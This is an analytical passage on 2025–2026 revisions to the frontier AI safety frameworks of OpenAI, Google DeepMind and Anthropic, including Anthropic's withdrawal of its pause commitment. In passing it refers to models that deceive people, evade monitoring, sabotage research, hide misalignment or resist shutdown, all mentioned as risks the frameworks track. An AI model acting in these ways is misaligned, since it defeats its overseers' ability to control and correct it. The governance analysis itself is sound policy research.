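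In version 2.1, effective March 31, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined but promised to define before training or releasing any model that reached the threshold. The change tightened the framework, though it placed no immediate burden on Anthropic.

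Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research, which had covered models that could either automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate progress. After the split, automating entry-level work required ASL-3 security and a written case that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own, while dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4 security. The split covered no new danger, and it is unclear whether it tightened or loosened the policy.

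In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. For example, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests before building a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change loosened the framework, because the company could now build an ASL-3 model without having decided how it would recognize a more dangerous one. Anthropic's shorter public summary described only the new promise and called the revision a set of minor, clarifying updates.

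Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. A model might be dangerous in biology but harmless in AI research, so it makes little sense to define a single set of tests for "the next level." Anthropic had already taken this view in October 2024, before the US presidential election, when it stopped using safety levels to classify whole models and began using them to describe groups of safeguards. But the 2025 change also freed Anthropic from work it would soon have had to finish.

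Version 2.2, effective May 14, changed one footnote, about employees who might steal a model. Anthropic had previously promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against the employees best placed to steal a model.

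Anthropic argued that theft by employees mattered little to the dangers that ASL-3 covers. In biology, the concern is that large numbers of people will get access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone was a more likely cause than theft. In AI research, the concern is sabotage by the model itself. But a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unprotected model, which weakens the argument about biology. If theft mattered so little, Anthropic would also have less reason to protect the weights against outside criminals, which the standard still required.

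Anthropic's practice may have been better than its standard required. In October 2024 it described nonbinding plans to replace standing access to model weights with temporary access for the few people who needed it. The plans were aimed at the same employees that the footnote later excluded. They also make the official reason less convincing, because the company had thought these controls worth building seven months earlier.

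On May 22, eight days after the footnote changed, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show the model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic said that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the thresholds. It added that activating the safeguards early would simplify releases and let it learn how to improve the safeguards and reduce their effect on users.

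The activation is stronger evidence than any of the wording. Anthropic had to pay for the filters, and it estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. No American law required any of this, and on the day of the activation the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic could have announced that the evidence was inconclusive and released the model under its old safeguards, but only by breaking or rewriting its own policy.

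Anthropic also kept its pause commitment throughout 2025, until the February 2026 rewrite. If it couldn't meet the ASL-3 security standard for a model, or find temporary measures that were as good, it would delete that model's weights and stop training equally or more capable models. Anthropic said the temporary measures would make these steps rare.

### How the changes compare with the predictions

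The three developers made 27 changes, of which 12 loosen a framework, 9 tighten one and 6 are unclear. Ten of the loosening changes are in OpenAI's version 2, and none are in Google DeepMind's three revisions. The totals depend on how finely one divides the clauses, so the differences between companies are more informative than the overall balance.

OpenAI's revisions fit the version of the regulatory explanation that credits Biden's executive order. The order had told companies to report on four dangers, and within three months of its revocation OpenAI stopped tracking two of them, persuasion and self-replication. It also dropped its promise of government access. But Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in 2025 and volunteered to inform governments of serious risks, and Anthropic continued to cite the 2023 White House commitments in its policy. Because this explanation fits only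 one of the three companies, it is a poor account of why all three have frameworks.

The threat of federal legislation explains more of the changes. It accounts for OpenAI giving up its fixed test schedule and Anthropic narrowing its security standard. It does not account for OpenAI making its security practices compulsory, or for both companies retaining their promises to halt. On this explanation, loosening should also have increased as the year went on, but the last revision of 2025, Google DeepMind's, mostly tightened its framework.

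European law best explains Google DeepMind's later revisions. It is the weakest explanation for Anthropic's footnote, which reduced the company's protection against insiders. Eight weeks after that change, the EU published its final Code, which requires signatories to plan for insider threats, and Anthropic signed it. The footnote still promised protection against "basic" insiders, so Anthropic may not have had to change anything to comply, but it was clearly not moving toward the Code.

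The advocacy explanation correctly predicts that OpenAI, which had lost its leading safety researchers in 2024, would loosen more than Anthropic. It doesn't predict that Google DeepMind would loosen least, since advocates seem to have had less influence there than at Anthropic. A better explanation is that Google DeepMind's first version was vague, so there was little in it to weaken. Even in version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended weaker security for models that could help with biological weapons than Anthropic required.

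Anthropic's footnote is the hardest change to explain by safety advocacy. Anthropic's safety staff had not lost influence, and the company had recently hired Karnofsky to work on the policy. If a technical lesson prompted the change, nobody seems to have published it beforehand.

Most of the changes don't help decide between the two explanations. Fourteen match a prediction from each, including all of OpenAI's loosening, which could have followed from less pressure in Washington or from the departure of its safety staff. Seven match only the advocacy explanation, and one matches only the regulatory explanation. These counts favor advocacy less than they seem to, because any burdensome rule that a company keeps or adds counts as a match for the advocacy explanation. The regulatory matches are even weaker evidence, since they rely on three different versions of the explanation, and no version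 accounts for more than nine changes.

In the table, "order," "legislation" and "any law" stand for the three versions of the regulatory explanation. The other three labels apply to the advocacy explanation. "Persistence" means that a company kept or added a burdensome rule. "Lesson" means that the company's reason for a change, or the research behind it, predates the revision. "Influence" means that the company loosened a rule after losing senior safety staff.

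| Change | Score | Developer's reason | Regulatory prediction | Advocacy prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025)** | | | | |
| Safeguards Reports replace a second test score | Unclear | Repeating the tests was flawed | None | None |
| Halt at Critical reworded | Unclear | None | None | Persistence |
| Security practices for High models compulsory | Tightens | More capable models are coming | None | Persistence |
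| Lower bar for Critical in cyberattacks | Tightens | None | None | Persistence |
| Biology comparison fixed at 2021 | Tightens | Track harms that AI makes newly possible | None | Persistence |
| Higher bar for Critical in biology | Loosens | Critical means a new kind of threat | Legislation | Influence |
| Higher bar for Critical in self-improvement | Loosens | A distinct risk with its own tests | Legislation | Influence |
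| Self-replication moved to research list | Loosens | Danger not yet well understood | Order | Influence |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research list | Loosens | Classified knowledge, physical barriers | Legislation | Lesson |
| Persuasion dropped | Loosens | Does not fit the criteria | Order | Influence |
| Fine-tuned versions no longer always tested | Loosens | None | Legislation | Influence |
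| Tests during training optional | Loosens | Faster releases need faster tests | Legislation | Influence |
| Promised audits and yearly drills dropped | Loosens | Constant testing replaces drills; none for audits | Legislation | Influence |
| Promise of government access dropped | Loosens | None | Order | Influence |
| Competitor clause added | Loosens | Rivals may raise the overall risk | Legislation | Influence |
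| **Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025)** | | | | |
| Safety case before general release | Tightens | Fit safeguards to each danger | None | Persistence |
| Security level recommended for each misuse threshold | Unclear | Match security to the harm from theft | None | None |
| Deceptive alignment levels | Unclear | Prepare for models that undermine control | None | None |
| **Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025)** | | | | |
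| Safety cases for large internal uses | Tightens | Internal use can be dangerous too | Any law | Persistence |
| Manipulation threshold | Tightens | Builds on earlier research | Any law | Lesson |
| Sharper threshold definitions | Unclear | Focus on the most critical threats | None | None |
| **Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026)** | | | | |
| Tracked Capability Levels | Tightens | Spot less extreme risks sooner | None | Persistence |
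| Security Level 2+ for misuse | Tightens | None | Any law | Persistence |
| **Anthropic, version 2.1 (March 2025)** | | | | |
| Threshold for help to state weapons programs | Tightens | Clarify when ASL-3 is not enough | None | Persistence |
| AI research threshold split | Unclear | Clarify when ASL-3 is not enough | None | None |
| Tests for the next level no longer due in advance | Loosens | Capabilities do not come in neat levels | Legislation | Lesson |
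| **Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025)** | | | | |
| Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosens | Theft by staff matters little to these dangers | Legislation | None |

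## Manipulation risk and the split between voluntary and legal documents

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about manipulation in 2025. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April, the EU included harmful manipulation in its Code of Practice in July, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September. Both companies signed the Code, so their disagreement lets us check whether frameworks follow legal texts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published compliance documents too, so we can compare what they promise under a legal duty with what they promise voluntarily.

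### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* applied the same release rule to persuasion as to the other three dangers the company tracked, so on paper a model could be too persuasive to release.

Since version 2, OpenAI has tracked a danger only if it meets five criteria. The model's ability must plausibly lead to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

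OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which ones they failed. It pointed to its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A propaganda campaign that swung an election would be hard to measure in those terms. Persuasion might also fail the last criterion, because campaigns usually work slowly, which gives opponents time to respond.

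These are reasonable arguments, but OpenAI published the criteria in the same document in which it used them to drop persuasion, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the decision or were written to fit it. OpenAI also explained its choices unevenly. It justified tracking AI self-improvement by calling it plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, which covers three of the five criteria. It left persuasion off its list of research categories, which includes nuclear weapons and self-replication.

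Goldman and Kahn reported the change under a headline about OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. That is a fair description of the framework, but OpenAI said it would still address persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The company's own measures mostly concern how a model behaves and how people use it after release, and none sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

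The timing fits the version of the regulatory explanation that credits Biden's executive order. But OpenAI had named persuasion as a danger before he signed it, so the order can at most have helped keep the category in the framework.

### The EU's list and Google DeepMind's threshold

The EU finished its Code three months after OpenAI's revision. Signatories must assess four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Kodama and Chen compare this list with the one in California's SB 53, which has no equivalent of manipulation. SB 53 covers CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, models that evade human control, and models that act on their own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

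METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies to adapt, based mainly on the Code. It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A company that follows the template analyzes all four risks, whatever other risks it finds. For each of the four, it defines at least one level of danger that its models have not yet reached and describes the safeguards it would need at that level.

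Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts," causing additional harm on a severe scale. Flynn and colleagues explained that the threshold builds on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that a Google representative, asked what the company was doing about the danger, said it had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Neither explanation mentions the Code.

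The appeal to research is credible, since Google DeepMind researchers published a paper on the mechanisms of AI persuasion in April 2024, seven months before the first draft of the Code. But version 2.0 of the company's framework, published in February 2025, had no manipulation threshold, so the research alone doesn't explain why the company added one by September. Google DeepMind may have needed the time to develop its tests, or it may have acted because the Code was now final.

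The wording offers some evidence for each possibility. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns changes in people's beliefs during their interactions with a model, whereas the Code's definition concerns the targeting of populations and decision-makers. A company writing mainly for a regulator would probably have reused the regulator's words.

But Flynn and colleagues also described a risk assessment in which the company identifies risks, analyzes the model's capabilities and explicitly determines whether the risks are acceptable. METR's template, which follows the Code, has the same three steps in the same order. Risk managers in other industries use similar steps, so the resemblance is at most weak evidence of the Code's influence. Most likely, Google DeepMind's researchers supplied the content of the threshold, while the Code influenced its timing and the procedure around it.

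Google DeepMind kept the threshold in version 3.1 (April 2026) but did not give manipulation one of the new lower levels for less extreme harm.

### Two documents instead of one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers cyber offense, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. It describes capability levels for these risks, safeguards against them, protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. Anthropic's list of risks does not include manipulation, so it looks more like California's than the EU's, although Anthropic signed the Code and intends the framework to meet "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements."

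The same announcement describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. Anthropic wants it to reflect best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face." Anthropic would address additional or different legal requirements in separate documents.

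OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. It is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. OpenAI described it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. The company plans to keep developing the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

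OpenAI's compliance document has a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The compliance document covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, the same figures as in California's law. Its definition of harmful manipulation begins with "the strategic distortion of human behavior," which is nearly identical to a phrase in METR's template that comes from the Code.

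After that definition, there is little about manipulation. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks and divides each into three tiers. It has no tiers for manipulation and writes that its approach "remains exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area." It believes that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

"Nascency" is an odd reason for OpenAI to give, since it had defined four levels of persuasion risk in 2023. The lack of tiers also falls short of METR's template, which calls for at least one tier beyond current capabilities for each risk. METR warns that its template may not fully match the Code, so this gap does not prove that OpenAI broke its commitments as a signatory.

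Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a separate compliance document. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher tentatively welcomes this and writes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate their legal frameworks from their voluntary ones.

The companies probably had a legal motive for keeping two documents. SB 53 holds a company to whatever it has published, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Each promise in the legal document therefore creates a risk of fines, and a cautious lawyer would keep those promises modest. The company can still publish more ambitious plans in the second document. OpenAI's division of work fits this motive, since its legal department oversees changes to the compliance document while the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework.

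The split leaves the more ambitious promises with less legal protection. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any modification within 30 days. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its compliance document, with its reasons, by that deadline, but the promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

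The split between voluntary and legal documents does, however, help researchers study how laws affect frameworks. Google DeepMind's single document mixes what the company would have written anyway with what it wrote because of the law.

### What each OpenAI document contains

If a commitment appears only in the compliance document, the law is probably the reason the company wrote it down. If it appears only in the voluntary framework, the company has kept it without a legal duty. A commitment in both documents is less informative, because the company could have kept it because of the law or by choice.

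| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make biological or chemical weapons | High threshold | Tier 2, in the same words |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Listed, without tiers |
| Models that deceive people or evade monitoring | Research categories, without thresholds | Part of the tiers for loss of control, mostly "exploratory" |
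| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Models covered | Any that could plausibly reach a new threshold | Models that the Californian or EU rules define as covered |
| Response to a Critical capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No halt |
| Response to a rival's unsafe release | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions | Not mentioned |

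Manipulation is the clearest case of a risk added for legal reasons. A year before OpenAI listed it in the compliance document, the company explained in writing why it did not belong in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not seem to have changed its mind. In 2025 it planned to deal with persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations, and in 2026 it suggested that monitoring after release may be the best way to address manipulation. OpenAI probably would not have listed manipulation without the Code.

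The law added very little, though. OpenAI had already been investigating influence operations, and the new entry has no threshold, test or condition for release. Its voluntary 2023 rule, under which a High score for persuasion would have blocked a release, was stricter than what it wrote in 2026 under a legal duty. OpenAI reserves the right to change its approach to manipulation substantially, so it might add tiers later.

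Anthropic's documents show a similar pattern with other dangers. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. They note that cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, only a capability that Anthropic was assessing. Anthropic had included all three in its compliance framework two months earlier. At both companies, the legal document lists more dangers than the voluntary one.

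OpenAI's promise to halt development is the best example of a commitment that exceeds the law. SB 53 does not require a halt. The EU Code comes closer, because under METR's template a company continues to develop, sell or use a model only if it considers the risk acceptable. But OpenAI named in advance the capabilities that would stop its work, while under the Code a company that found such a capability could still decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. In its compliance document, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not say what happens to development if the risk is unacceptable.

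This supports the advocacy explanation, which predicts that burdensome clauses survive even when no law requires them. The support is limited, because OpenAI has not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The clause was still in the framework when OpenAI wrote its compliance document, but the company had not publicly reconsidered it after SB 53 and the Code took effect. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 will be a better test, because the company will have to decide whether to keep a promise that it left out of its legal document.

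Some voluntary commitments add less to legal requirements than they appear to. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out that these reports contain broadly the same information as the reports SB 53 and the EU Code require. Anthropic goes beyond the law mainly by publishing its reports online, with some redactions.

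Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it says gives the public much more detail than existing laws require. But it does not treat these goals as hard commitments. The roadmap shows that Anthropic will disclose more than the law requires, but it is weaker evidence that the company will bind itself to do more than the law requires.

### Laws modelled on frameworks

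A weakness of the comparison is that lawmakers modelled SB 53 and the EU Code partly on the companies' frameworks, so a framework may agree with the law because the law drew on it.

There is plenty of evidence that the voluntary frameworks influenced later regulation. Anthropic claims that the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. Williams and Freund, who work outside the companies, describe the frameworks as a foundation for all three. The content of SB 53 supports this view, since it requires developers to publish their capability thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, which is roughly what Anthropic published in September 2023.

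*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's advisers published three months before the governor signed SB 53, also encouraged policymakers to use industry expertise and recognize leading safety practices. It warned that early choices about design and governance can have lasting effects, which may help explain why a format that a small group of researchers invented in 2023 is now part of the law. In Europe, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched companies' existing practices to the Code's safety and security measures in the month the EU finished the Code.

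Companies also campaigned for such laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in 2025 it proposed a federal law that would require the largest developers to publish frameworks. It argued that putting existing practices into law would keep companies from quietly abandoning them as competition intensified. Anthropic may have been sincere, but it may also have wanted the law to impose the same costs on less careful rivals, the motive that led DuPont to support a ban on CFCs. Lawfare noted that SB 53 formalizes what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did voluntarily, and compels transparency from companies that had not followed the best practices. It gave the example of xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing.

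Agreement between a framework and a law is therefore weak evidence that the law came first. For biological weapons, the framework clearly came first. OpenAI's second and third tiers repeat, almost word for word, the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, which OpenAI wrote before the EU finished the Code or California passed its law.

The frameworks could even be the reason the Code covers manipulation. OpenAI was tracking persuasion eleven months before the Code's first draft, and the drafters may have taken the idea from OpenAI. They may equally have taken it from the EU's own AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems.

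But this influence cannot explain why OpenAI listed manipulation again in 2026, because by then the company had dropped it and argued against including it. A match between a framework and a law is much better evidence of legal influence when the company lacked or had rejected the provision before the law required it, and added it afterwards. OpenAI's entry on manipulation meets this standard. So does Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, although the company's research is a plausible alternative cause. Capability thresholds and the protection of model weights do not meet it, since companies had both before any law required them.

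If legal texts strongly influence frameworks, companies should have started to add the provisions that most of them lacked when the EU finished the Code. In METR's template, a company looks for risks beyond the four named ones and decides how much risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published five months after the final Code, found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. OpenAI had promised in its 2023 beta to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, so at least one company had thought of the idea long before the Code.

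This suggests that the Code had little effect on the voluntary frameworks in its first months. But the European Commission could not yet enforce it, and companies may have been preparing separate documents instead. OpenAI's compliance document, which came later, includes a process for identifying risks and a section on deciding whether they are acceptable, but it lists only the four risks that the Code names.

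Lawmakers also copied only parts of the frameworks. California made the duty to publish, the capability thresholds and the internal governance enforceable, but it left out the promise to stop developing a model, the most demanding part of METR's 2023 proposal to companies. A company that drops that promise therefore breaks no Californian law as long as the promise was not in its legal document.

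## Anthropic's end to its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic had closer ties to the safety advocates than OpenAI or Google DeepMind did, and it had made the most demanding promise of the three, to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It kept this pause commitment through both 2025 revisions of its policy and withdrew it in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Both the regulation and the advocacy explanations have to account for the withdrawal and its date, thirteen months after the U.S. government revoked Executive Order 14110.

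### What the old policy promised

Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic used to call its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But in a 2023 footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened this exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the U.S. government.

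Anthropic weakened its promise three weeks before the 2024 election, while the executive order was still in force. Falling federal pressure can't explain that step unless the company was already acting on the election result it expected.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic attributes the end of its pause commitment to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers were careful but one careful developer achieves little. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

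The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
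| Helping expert teams make new and worse weapons | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
| Sabotage by models with wide access and some autonomy | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
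| Dramatically faster research | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The second row shows how far Anthropic retreated. In 2025 it expected models that could help a state weapons program to need ASL-4 safeguards. Now it promises only ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses and recommends the stronger security to the industry. In the last row, Anthropic recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but it doesn't promise to build them.

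Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards for future models, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two kinds of publication Anthropic added, lists goals on which the company grades itself. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished on October 6, 2026.

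Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's released models and some that only its staff use. If Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on that argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors, must both approve the report.

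Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix on competitors describes two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and release. Both involve highly capable models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

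If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, could make that argument, it would delay until its own safety measures were at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

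If Anthropic and two competitors are about equally advanced and one of the competitors is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. One careless competitor close behind is enough to remove that duty, and Anthropic thought this case likely enough to prepare for.

The burden of proof has also shifted. In May 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous and apply safeguards because it couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold. Uncertainty now removes a reason to wait, because the new duty to delay arises only if Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

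### The amendments up to version 3.4

Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In the policy, Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which is a statement of intent and doesn't bind the company. Version 3.2, from late April, did add a constraint by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

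In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping an expert team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist (there are perhaps hundreds) whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so it is unclear whether the revision loosens or tightens the policy.

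The threshold for AI research matters more because it defines a highly capable model and so determines when the promises to delay apply. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible major cause.

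Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Suppose the yearly gain without AI falls from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools bring it back to 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate, since a 9-fold gain equals two 3-fold gains in a row, but the threshold isn't met because total progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable, but it means AI could do a large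 share of the research before the promises to delay take effect.

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but the company now has to show the full report to only 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. This weakens a safeguard, because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much. Anthropic does not seem to have published a later version as of early December.

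### Anthropic's reasons and its verdict

In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic describes three problems that together made the old policy hard to keep.

The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

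It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate," in which governments had come to favor competitiveness and growth.

Finally, a company acting alone might not be able to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

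Looking back on its original theory of change, Anthropic counts as successes the race to the top, the better filters the policy pushed it to build, and an ASL-3 standard that proved affordable. Companies could do all of this without governments, whereas the hopes that disappointed Anthropic depended on persuading others. This gives some support to the advocacy explanation, since it suggests that a framework can change a company's behavior without a law behind it. The evidence is limited, however, because Anthropic was assessing its own policy.

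### Karnofsky's defense and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design. He doesn't think the poor prospects for regulation prompted the change, since he had known about them for some time.

He thinks the worst flaw was the effect on Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, a very damaging step that he believed would bring little public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expects honest reports to be easier to write when a bad finding doesn't automatically force the company to stop.

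In the section headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behavior. If they do, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the catastrophic harm. A company that had to prove its safeguards adequate before continuing would have had a strong reason to word this differently.

Karnofsky also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. Some companies close behind would welcome it as an opportunity, and because the evidence of danger is ambiguous, Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist." He doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is in tension with the policy's own rationale. If some competitors would continue even after everyone else had stopped, only enforceable rules, not matching promises, could hold them back.

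He thinks Anthropic can put pressure on itself without the threat of a pause, because its leaders still publicly endorse the goals. He compares setting the new goals to a runner aiming for a personal record instead of a world record and running faster as a result.

Critics in the comments answered that Anthropic had let people believe its pause commitment was binding. One recalled employees telling him that the company would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had told them that such protection was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the rule before it had to comply. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he had only described the policy, and that its text was clear about when Anthropic would pause. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

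Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally, although the company always had the right to revise the policy.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had to either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worried that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a broken promise, and that other developers would copy the looser policy but not the new reports.

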